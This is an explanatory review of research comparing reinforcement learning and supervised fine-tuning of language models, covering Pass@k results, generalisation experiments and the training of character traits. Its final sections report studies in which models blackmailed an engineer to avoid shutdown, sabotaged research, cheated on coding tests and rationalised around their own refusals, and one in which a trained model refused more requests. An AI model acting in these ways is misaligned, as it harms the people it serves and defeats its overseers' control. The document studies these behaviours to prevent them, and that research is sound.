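Researchers use Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, to tell these cases apart. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. After RL, the models did better on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems (scores in per cent):

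| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After RL training, the model's first-attempt success rate on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the original model solved 23 at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19 at least once, all of which the original model had also solved.

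Yue and colleagues also fine-tuned nothing but sampled from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions.

The distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, so a stronger teacher's demonstrations had extended the range of problems the model could solve, while RL had not. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL keeps language models close to the responses that pretraining made likely, because very different responses are usually nonsense and receive a penalty.

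A smaller test in *What Broke & Why* had a similar result. RL raised Qwen3-14B's success on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but its Pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since training with penalties alone preserved Pass@256 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Pass@k has weaknesses as a measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. The average can also hide new abilities, since it falls if a model starts solving five problems but stops solving eight others. Many tests also leave little room for gains. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that existing base models solve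 nearly all of AIME 2024 and another standard test, MATH-500, within 1,024 attempts.

### New abilities from familiar steps

RL can help a model learn a solution it has never seen by strengthening the solution's parts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will then produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, on average. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 50%, it will produce the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts, and RL can start to reinforce it.

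*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports something like this in a puzzle where every step could be checked. The model had to shrink a string of letters to a single target letter using rules such as "replace dff with b". It had learned single replacements in pretraining, but the harder puzzles needed more of them than its 256-token limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, it solved puzzles at both levels within 16 attempts.

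The model did so by combining replacements into single steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The model first got better at single replacements, then began to combine them, and later reused the combinations that worked.

SFT on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled. It produced many shortcuts too, though most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by counting how often a step appears in successes and failures on the same puzzle. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, suppose that $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain the step. GRPO's push on that step is then proportional to

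$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes and three of four failures, the formula gives 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. SFT trains only on the successes, so it reinforces the shortcut in the one success that contains it. Over many fresh samples, the two methods' average updates should point in the same direction, so GRPO's advantage presumably comes from the small groups used in practice. The formula doesn't account for how each update affects other steps.

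The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits. On four levels too long for its step-by-step method, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. In seven of nine cases, the trained model applied a shortcut that no training problem had required. In both tasks, however, the token limit put the answers out of reach. The model learned to compress a procedure it already knew, which is a narrower gain than discovering an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

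### Where the dispute stands

Experiments differ on how much a model must already know before RL can teach it to combine skills. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that models which had learned two operations separately could learn through RL to apply one after the other, and that imitation on the same data did not teach this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended models' ability from chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only if the earlier SFT had included some two-calculation chains. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills seldom taught models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

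Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit, then used RL to train them on sequences of both. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, in per cent, depended on how many worked sequences it had seen before RL:

| Worked sequences | k = 1 before RL | k = 1 after RL | k = 64 before RL | k = 64 after RL |
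|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

With no worked sequences, the model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them, so RL had no successes to reinforce. With 100 sequences, it succeeded occasionally, and RL greatly increased the range of problems it could solve. With 300 sequences, it could already solve most of the problems, so RL mainly improved its success rate on the first attempt, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

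Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception because it had seen no worked sequences and solved none of the test problems before RL, yet succeeded in 48% of attempts afterwards. Qu then found that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to start working, and they hadn't shown up earlier because the test used different problems.

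The starting point also matters in larger studies. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32 on school mathematics. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the same question with families of programming problems and concluded that RL can discover something new if developers train with care. The current evidence contradicts the claim that RL can never extend a model's practical range, but it includes no example of a pass-or-fail reward teaching a solution that the model never reached during training. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and much shorter training runs than the leading developers can afford.

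A few demonstrations can supply the first successes that RL then reinforces. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

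Partial credit can also get learning started. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. When a second model also gave credit for five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92.2%. But choosing those five results required knowing the solution. And another copy of the model, which the researchers had first trained to avoid the correct answer, learned to earn much of the partial credit but never solved the problem.

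## Does reinforcement learning generalise where supervised fine-tuning memorises?

Two models that score equally well on their training task can perform very differently once a detail of the task changes. According to a widely repeated slogan, models trained with RL cope with such changes, while models trained with SFT have only memorised their examples. The slogan comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

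### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model must write an equation that equals 24, using the numbers on four playing cards exactly once each. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through city streets, choosing an action at each point. Each task has a text version and an image version, in which the model must also recognise the cards or landmarks.

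The researchers changed the rules after training. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model learned to turn by compass direction ("north") and was tested on relative directions ("left"). The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model had the information it needed.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT on expert answers or RL, using the same estimated amount of computing for each. In the RL version of the card game, the model had up to five attempts at each hand and received a message from a checking program after each failure. A correct equation scored 5 points, and errors lost between 1 and 3. The researchers also changed the images, replacing black cards with red ones and New York with other cities. The table gives the percentage scores on the changed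 tasks.

| Task and change | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (text), new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards (images), new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation (text), new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation (images), new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards (images), red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation (images), other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

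RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one. The percentages in the last row are less precise than they look, because they represent only 3, 2 and 14 of the test's 18 routes.

When the rules changed, most of the gap between RL and SFT came from SFT's losses. RL gained only 3.5 points on the text card game and 11 on text navigation, where SFT lowered the score from 80.8 to 1.3. That fall means the model had stopped doing something it could do before. If SFT had merely failed to teach anything transferable, the score would have stayed near 80.8.

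SFT clearly did worse than RL on the training rules in one case, the card game with images. Ten further SFT runs with other settings did not fix this. Chu and colleagues found that more SFT made the model worse at recognising the cards, while RL made it better. They suggest SFT concentrated on the reasoning tokens, which outnumber those that name the cards. The reward also subtracted 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so RL had a direct signal about recognition.

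RL still depended on SFT. When the researchers applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the program could not extract an answer to reward. RL also failed when it started from a model overtrained with SFT. That model got less than 1% of steps right under the new navigation rule, and RL could not restore the lost ability.

The repeated attempts also mattered. RL improved the score under the new card values by six points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but by only about half a point when it had one. Chu and colleagues therefore tried SFT on examples that included earlier errors and the checker's messages. The model still got worse under the new card values. They concluded that the problem lay in SFT itself and not in its data, although all of these examples used the original card values.

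### Transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same pattern outside games. They tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models to see how much of each model's improvement in mathematics carried over to other subjects. For a group of tests $g$, let $\Delta R_g$ be the average relative gain over the model's original version. Their transferability index is

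$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other scores by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means that training harmed the model's other abilities. RL-trained models consistently had a higher index than fine-tuned ones, whose index was often negative on tests that need little reasoning.

These models also differed in size, data and much else, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics examples. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote worked solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO and gave the model only the reward for a right answer. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows:

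| Tests | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics therefore did generalise to other kinds of reasoning, with a gain of 15 points, but it made the model worse at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests this skill (last row), the score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT but was 70.0 after RL.

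Some of this harm probably affects the form of the answers. In HaluEval, a model must judge, yes or no, whether a text contains invented information. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably not answering in the required form. Huan and colleagues also had the models write a resignation email and compared each token with the original model's preferences. SFT had changed the ranking of 158 tokens, many of them words of hesitation such as "Wait" and "Hmm", while RL had changed 14. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT on another model's answers moves a model further from its starting point.

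### The rule that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used the text card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, to examine what a fine-tuned model does when the rules change. In Sokoban, the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right" during training, but the test prompts renamed them as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. After SFT on correct moves, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar names and none with the new ones.

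The researchers then gave the model prompts with the new names but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved the same way in the card game. It scored 71% under the training rule and 68% when the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring followed the old one. The models could still play both games, but they ignored the sentence that stated the rule.

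SFT had not trained the models to use the sentence stating the rule, because that sentence was the same in every example. As in the earlier problem from learning theory, the demonstrations fitted two policies equally well, "follow the stated rule" and "always count a king as 10".

Varying the stated rule during training removes the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues replaced Sokoban's move names with random words in each example and used several sets of values for the card game. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in per cent. The hard version of Sokoban has a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

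| Training | Sokoban, familiar names | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, hard | Cards, training values | Cards, values 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 |
| SFT, answers, varied rules | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 |

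Training on varied rules almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves, but it raised the score on the card values that Chu and colleagues had tested only from 6% to 7%. None of the varied rules used a value above 10, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the prompt. Worked reasoning raised the score to 86%. The unchanging prompt therefore explains only part of the original result.

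The comparison with RL is not quite fair. Lin and colleagues report no RL run with varied rules, so the closest match to RL is SFT on worked reasoning without varied rules. In that comparison, SFT did better with numbered moves, 80% to 69%, but RL did better with arbitrary symbols, 55% to 22%. The worked reasoning also came from Qwen3-8B after the researchers had trained it with RL on each task, so SFT was imitating a model that had learned the game through rewards.

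They also added a penalty to SFT for moving the parameters away from the original model. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 62% of puzzles with numbered moves instead of none, but its success rate with the familiar names fell from 92% to 77%. The penalty preserved the model's use of the prompt but reduced how much it learned.

### Stopping too early

Huan and colleagues' result also depends on how long training lasts. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they found the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and losses in following instructions. When they continued for eight passes, scores on many tests unrelated to mathematics first fell, then recovered and finally rose above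 the original model's.

Response length rose sharply when scores were low and shrank as they recovered. Early in training, the model wrote long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths. Its later responses were shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model copies the length of the reasoning before it learns how to reason.

They also compared several kinds of demonstration, each with about 20,000 examples and eight passes. The scores are again in per cent:

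| Demonstrations | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same, with the reasoning removed | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| A number game, long reasoning | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

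The number game in the last row is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It is nearly the same game as GeneralPoints. Chu and colleagues found that SFT on GeneralPoints did not carry over even to new card values, whereas SFT on Countdown improved performance in science and programming. The demonstrations explain much of the difference. The GeneralPoints examples contained the cards and an equation, while the Countdown examples recorded a search, with failed attempts, backtracking and checks, which are also useful in other subjects.

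A model needs enough ability to learn from the training examples. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or got worse on every test after the same training on mathematics. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started out weaker at reasoning, and it gained less than one point on a standard mathematics test from the Countdown examples.

Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with SFT and with GRPO, using the same batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. SFT also had an advantage because it trained on solutions from a stronger model.

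SFT on long reasoning also made all three models tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B included justifications such as "for educational purposes" in its reasoning in 67% of its responses, compared with 6% before training and 31% after SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep trying until it found a way around an obstacle, and that this habit carried over to harmful requests, where the obstacle was its own tendency to refuse.

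### Reweighting the demonstrations

Yongliang Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed changing the loss instead of the data. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the proposal treats SFT as a badly weighted form of on-policy RL. For a demonstration $y^*$, the SFT update can be written as an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

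The symbol $\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]$ equals 1 if the model writes the demonstration and 0 otherwise. In this form, SFT is RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for the demonstration and 0 for any other response. SFT therefore gives the largest rewards to the demonstrations the model is least likely to write. The reward is 2 for a demonstration with a probability of one half, and 1,000 for one with a probability of one in a thousand.

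The correction multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives it. With a step size of one, SFT raises the score of a token with probability 0.01 by 0.99, while the corrected loss raises it by about 0.01. For a token with probability 0.5, the increases are 0.5 and 0.25. The corrected loss scales the update by $\pi(1-\pi)$, as an on-policy reward for that token would, although the model still didn't write the text.

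According to Lin and colleagues, this improves generalisation. It should also make it harder to learn anything to which the model assigns a very low probability, since those tokens now have almost no effect. Ren and colleagues point out that the experiments used solutions of uneven quality, and in their own tests ordinary SFT on that kind of data lowered most scores. Some of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring bad demonstrations, which careful selection could also remove.

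### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Most comparisons use the same questions for both methods but different numbers of answers. RL may train on eight attempts at a question where SFT trains on one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in stages.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve question sets from other areas, including science, planning, common sense and Chinese-language exams. RL with GRPO raised the average on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and the average in mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9. SFT on the same questions, with one correct solution each, did about the same as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tests, where its score depended on which model had written the solutions. The average on those tests was 34.9 with solutions from Qwen3-14B, a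 stronger model, 38.7 with solutions from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, and 40.1 with a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

The researchers then increased the number of solutions. For each question, they counted how many correct answers the model had produced during RL and gave SFT the same number, about 39,600 in all. This nearly closed the gap with RL. Finally, they added about 98,600 solutions with wrong final answers, so that SFT had as many solutions to each question as RL had, about 138,000 in total. These are the averages on the twelve tests with the full set:

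| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, all solutions from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, all solutions from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions matched RL, and the mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is about one standard error, and the researchers ran each kind of training only once, so it is not good evidence that SFT generalises better. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6 against RL's 42.5, so both experiments support a tie between SFT and RL.

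Two of the twelve tests account for much of the original gap. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should get about 10% right. SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on it, and 0.8% on the related MMLU-Pro+, while RL scored 45.7% and 31.8%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the fine-tuned model's answers were often in a format that could not be scored. Without these two tests, RL averages 44.7, SFT on single solutions from the RL-trained model averages 43.2, and SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B averages 41.7, so RL still leads, but by much less. Some of what the model learned from the larger datasets may have been how to present an answer.

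### Learning from wrong answers without penalties

In the full set, 71% of the solutions had wrong final answers. RL would give these a negative weight, but SFT made them more likely, just as it did the correct ones. The model still generalised slightly better than when it was trained on the correct solutions alone.

Hou and colleagues explain that a solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly sound reasoning. They had two models inspect 10,000 of the wrong solutions from each dataset. One judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the other in 82%. In another run, they replaced a tenth of the wrong solutions, about 10,000, with new correct ones, and the average fell only from 43.7 to 43.4. Because they replaced so few, this doesn't show that right and wrong solutions are equally useful overall.

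This seems to conflict with Setlur and colleagues' finding that imitating misleading steps made models worse. But they inserted those steps deliberately and tested the models on the same kind of mathematics. Hou and colleagues used natural errors and tested general reasoning, where how a model works through a problem may matter more than whether its final answer is right.

The extra computing does not explain the gain. When the researchers trained three times on the 39,600 correct solutions, which took about as much computing as training on the full set, the model did worse. Repeating a random part of the full set was also worse than using all of it. Ren and colleagues found the reverse on a smaller scale. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0% with the same number of updates. The studies used different data and learning rates,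 so neither result settles whether repetition or variety is better in general.

Variety probably helps because it includes rare methods. Hou and colleagues had a model label the techniques in each solution and found 138, such as parity arguments and generating functions. The attempts during RL covered 137 of them, compared with 101 for the dataset with one solution per question and 132 with eight solutions per question. They then removed solutions that used rare methods. The model trained on the remaining solutions used rare methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for the model trained on ordinary data.

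They also prove a version of this for a very simple one-layer model. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and the demonstrations use one of them often and the rest rarely. After SFT, the model can solve new problems that require a particular method if that method made up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations (about 22% for $K = 100$). If its share was $1/K$ or less (1% for $K = 100$), the model succeeds at most half the time. With RL, the model learns all the methods equally well.

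The last part of the theorem assumes an idealised kind of RL that starts with no preference among the methods and maximises the exact average reward. Real RL estimates that average from a few samples, and in experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Yue and colleagues, it tended to narrow the range of solutions. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to think SFT may miss rare methods, but a weaker reason to expect RL to keep them.

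### The objective or the data?

None of these studies kept everything the same except the training method.

| Study | The same for SFT and RL | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting model, training rule, estimated computing | RL had repeated attempts with messages from a checker |
| Huan and colleagues | Starting model, questions | SFT used a stronger model's solutions |
| Lin and colleagues | Original models, tasks | Only SFT had varied rules, and RL began after a brief round of SFT |
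| Ren and colleagues | Starting model, questions, number of updates | Total computing, and SFT used a stronger model's solutions |
| Hou and colleagues | Starting model, questions, number of solutions, cost of updates | The best SFT data came from the finished RL model |

The last study comes closest to separating the effect of the objective from that of the data. With the number of solutions fixed, using solutions from the RL-trained model instead of Qwen3-14B raised the SFT average by 7 points. Switching from SFT to RL, with solutions from much the same source, raised the average by 0.1. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on forgetting, SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run likewise came close to GRPO. RL's advantage on these tests therefore seems to come mostly from the data it generates.

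But those data were a product of RL. Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B could not have written the RL-trained model's solutions, at least not as often, and rewards and penalties had already shaped the model that wrote the wrong answers. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on generalisation produced by RL, but not that SFT could have produced it alone. This approach also requires a second training run in addition to the RL run. Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning also came from an RL-trained model. Stronger evidence for SFT would come from demonstrations that matched RL's results but weren't written by an RL-trained model. Ren and colleagues' demonstrations don't meet that standard either, because they came from Qwen3-32B, a heavily trained reasoning model.

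The slogan is therefore wrong as a general rule, but SFT is likely to transfer less than RL and to damage other abilities more when the demonstrations use one fixed prompt, bare answers or a single solution per question from an unrelated model. Changing the demonstrations can remove most of that difference. RL needs less data preparation because the model keeps producing new attempts in its own style, though Chu and colleagues' failed runs show that the model must already be able to produce a readable answer.

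Nearly all of these experiments trained models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they test reasoning rather than character. A new rule in the card game is written in the prompt, so a model generalises by reading the rule and calculating correctly. By contrast, an assistant reviewing a dull poem has to be honest when nothing in the prompt asks it to be. Developers also have no answer key for telling honest reviews from tactful evasions, whether they are selecting demonstrations or assigning rewards.

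## Are character traits better instilled by reward or by example?

There is no answer key for honesty as there is for mathematics problems, so developers usually have another language model judge responses against a written list of criteria.

A trait is a disposition that shows across many situations, so a single response is weak evidence of it. A model might call a poem dull because it is honest in general, or because its training included many harsh reviews of poetry. The review would be the same either way, and the difference would show only in other situations, such as when the model reports on its own failed attempt to fix a program. A developer can't list all such situations in advance, so the test of character training is how the model behaves in situations that the training left out.

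It is unclear whether language models have traits in this sense. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of honesty, safety and similar qualities. If the scores reflected general traits, a model that did well on one evaluation would tend to do well on others. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, but chance would rarely have produced more than 0.03. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% when the researchers shuffled the scores. The evaluations therefore measure something in common, but most of what each one measures is specific to it.

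### Rewarding fifteen traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues then used RL to train a model in fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what might go wrong, and corrigibility, which means staying open to correction and shutdown. A language model wrote the training conversations from descriptions of a trait and one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering. In one kind of conversation, a user wants to stop taking a medication, and the model has to help without ignoring the risks. Each conversation had its own criteria describing a good response and the failures to avoid.

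These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing on only the standard data. On 53 evaluations that other people had built or OpenAI already used, the trait-trained model did better on 44, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. The gain was smaller, 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations.

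The researchers also tested whether traits carry over from one field to others, using a run in which all the trait conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. The largest gain they highlight was on programming tasks where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. When they instead left out every conversation about health and science, the model still improved on health evaluations.

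This is transfer between subjects, though perhaps not between traits. An evaluation of cheating in code looks very different from a conversation about an unsupported medical claim, but a model's behavior in both may depend on the same tendency not to deceive. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and treat it as part of their hypothesis, since a trait is supposed to be a shared tendency of this kind.

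### The same conversations with another reward

The most informative control kept the trait conversations and changed only the reward, which now favored general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the trait. The model trained this way did not improve significantly over the comparison model on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the original reward had improved significantly on seven of them.

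The experiment doesn't compare rewards with examples, so it isn't evidence that rewards work better. In RL, only the reward indicates which responses are good, so changing it changes everything the model is taught. The equivalent change in SFT would keep the prompts but replace demonstrations of careful, truthful answers with demonstrations of generally helpful ones. The control does rule out the explanation that practice on difficult conversations is enough whatever the reward, so the reward criteria matter.

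Jagadeesh and colleagues did not run SFT on these conversations. Demonstrations that met the same criteria might have produced smaller, equal or larger gains.

The reward also made the model refuse more requests. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, and from 7% to 40% in an evaluation about users who depend on the model emotionally. Some of these refusals are appropriate, because many of the evaluations contain harmful requests. To find out how much of the improvement came from refusals, the researchers compared the two models only on questions that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average.

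However, seven of those 20 evaluations measured the trained traits themselves. The average gain on the other 13 was about 6 points. Two of those 13 test for scheming and for deception in the model's reasoning. The gain on these two was practically zero, so any improvement there may have come from refusing more often.

### Imitating the right action

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models a goal and had them act as agents in fictional companies, where they could pursue the goal by unethical means. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of SFT data to prevent such behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

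| Demonstrations | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Bait scenarios, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Bait scenarios, model declines and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 responses to scenarios much like those in the tests, after a judge had removed every response in which the model misbehaved. Training on it lowered the rate by only seven points. Kutasov and colleagues describe these responses as on-policy, so the run resembles a single round of 1–0 Reinforce in which a judge marks each action right or wrong. Such a mark doesn't distinguish a model that considered blackmail and rejected it from one that never noticed the opportunity.

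For the better dataset, the researchers added an instruction when they sampled the responses and deleted it before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty, objects openly to unjust rules and leaves final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed the model's values more often, in explanations visible to the user because the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning. The instruction may also have changed what the model did, for example by leading it to raise concerns with a manager. The drop from 15% to 3% therefore reflects better responses overall, not only the reasons they gave.

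Kutasov and colleagues also used comparative feedback to select responses for training, scoring them with the preference model from Anthropic's RL, a reward model trained on comparisons. This worked even less well than training on the responses that merely declined. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. Most of Claude's earlier alignment training was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses, so the preference model's comparisons may have covered few such scenarios.

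### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the smallest dataset, the model advises a user who has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. The user faces the temptation, whereas in the tests the model acts on its own and faces it directly. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

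On a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on advice also did better than both models trained on bait scenarios with ethical reasoning. Training on near-copies of a test shows the same weakness in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included bait scenarios, almost never resorts to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A good score on a test is therefore weak evidence of character when the developer has trained the model on near-copies of that test.

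Most of the benefit came from having Claude revise its answers when writing the data. Claude drafted an answer to each dilemma, then rewrote it to match the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the trained model misbehaved when tempted 19% of the time instead of about 1%. When the users' questions weren't rewritten, the rate rose only to 2%.

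The rewrite is a form of feedback, because Claude finds what is wrong with a particular response and corrects it. This blurs the line between reward and example even in this experiment, since a good demonstration may be the product of many judgements. But SFT trains only on the correction and doesn't use the draft as an example of a worse response.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, but they give no figures. This is the closest thing to a direct answer from a developer that has tried both methods, and it suggests that the method mattered less than the data.

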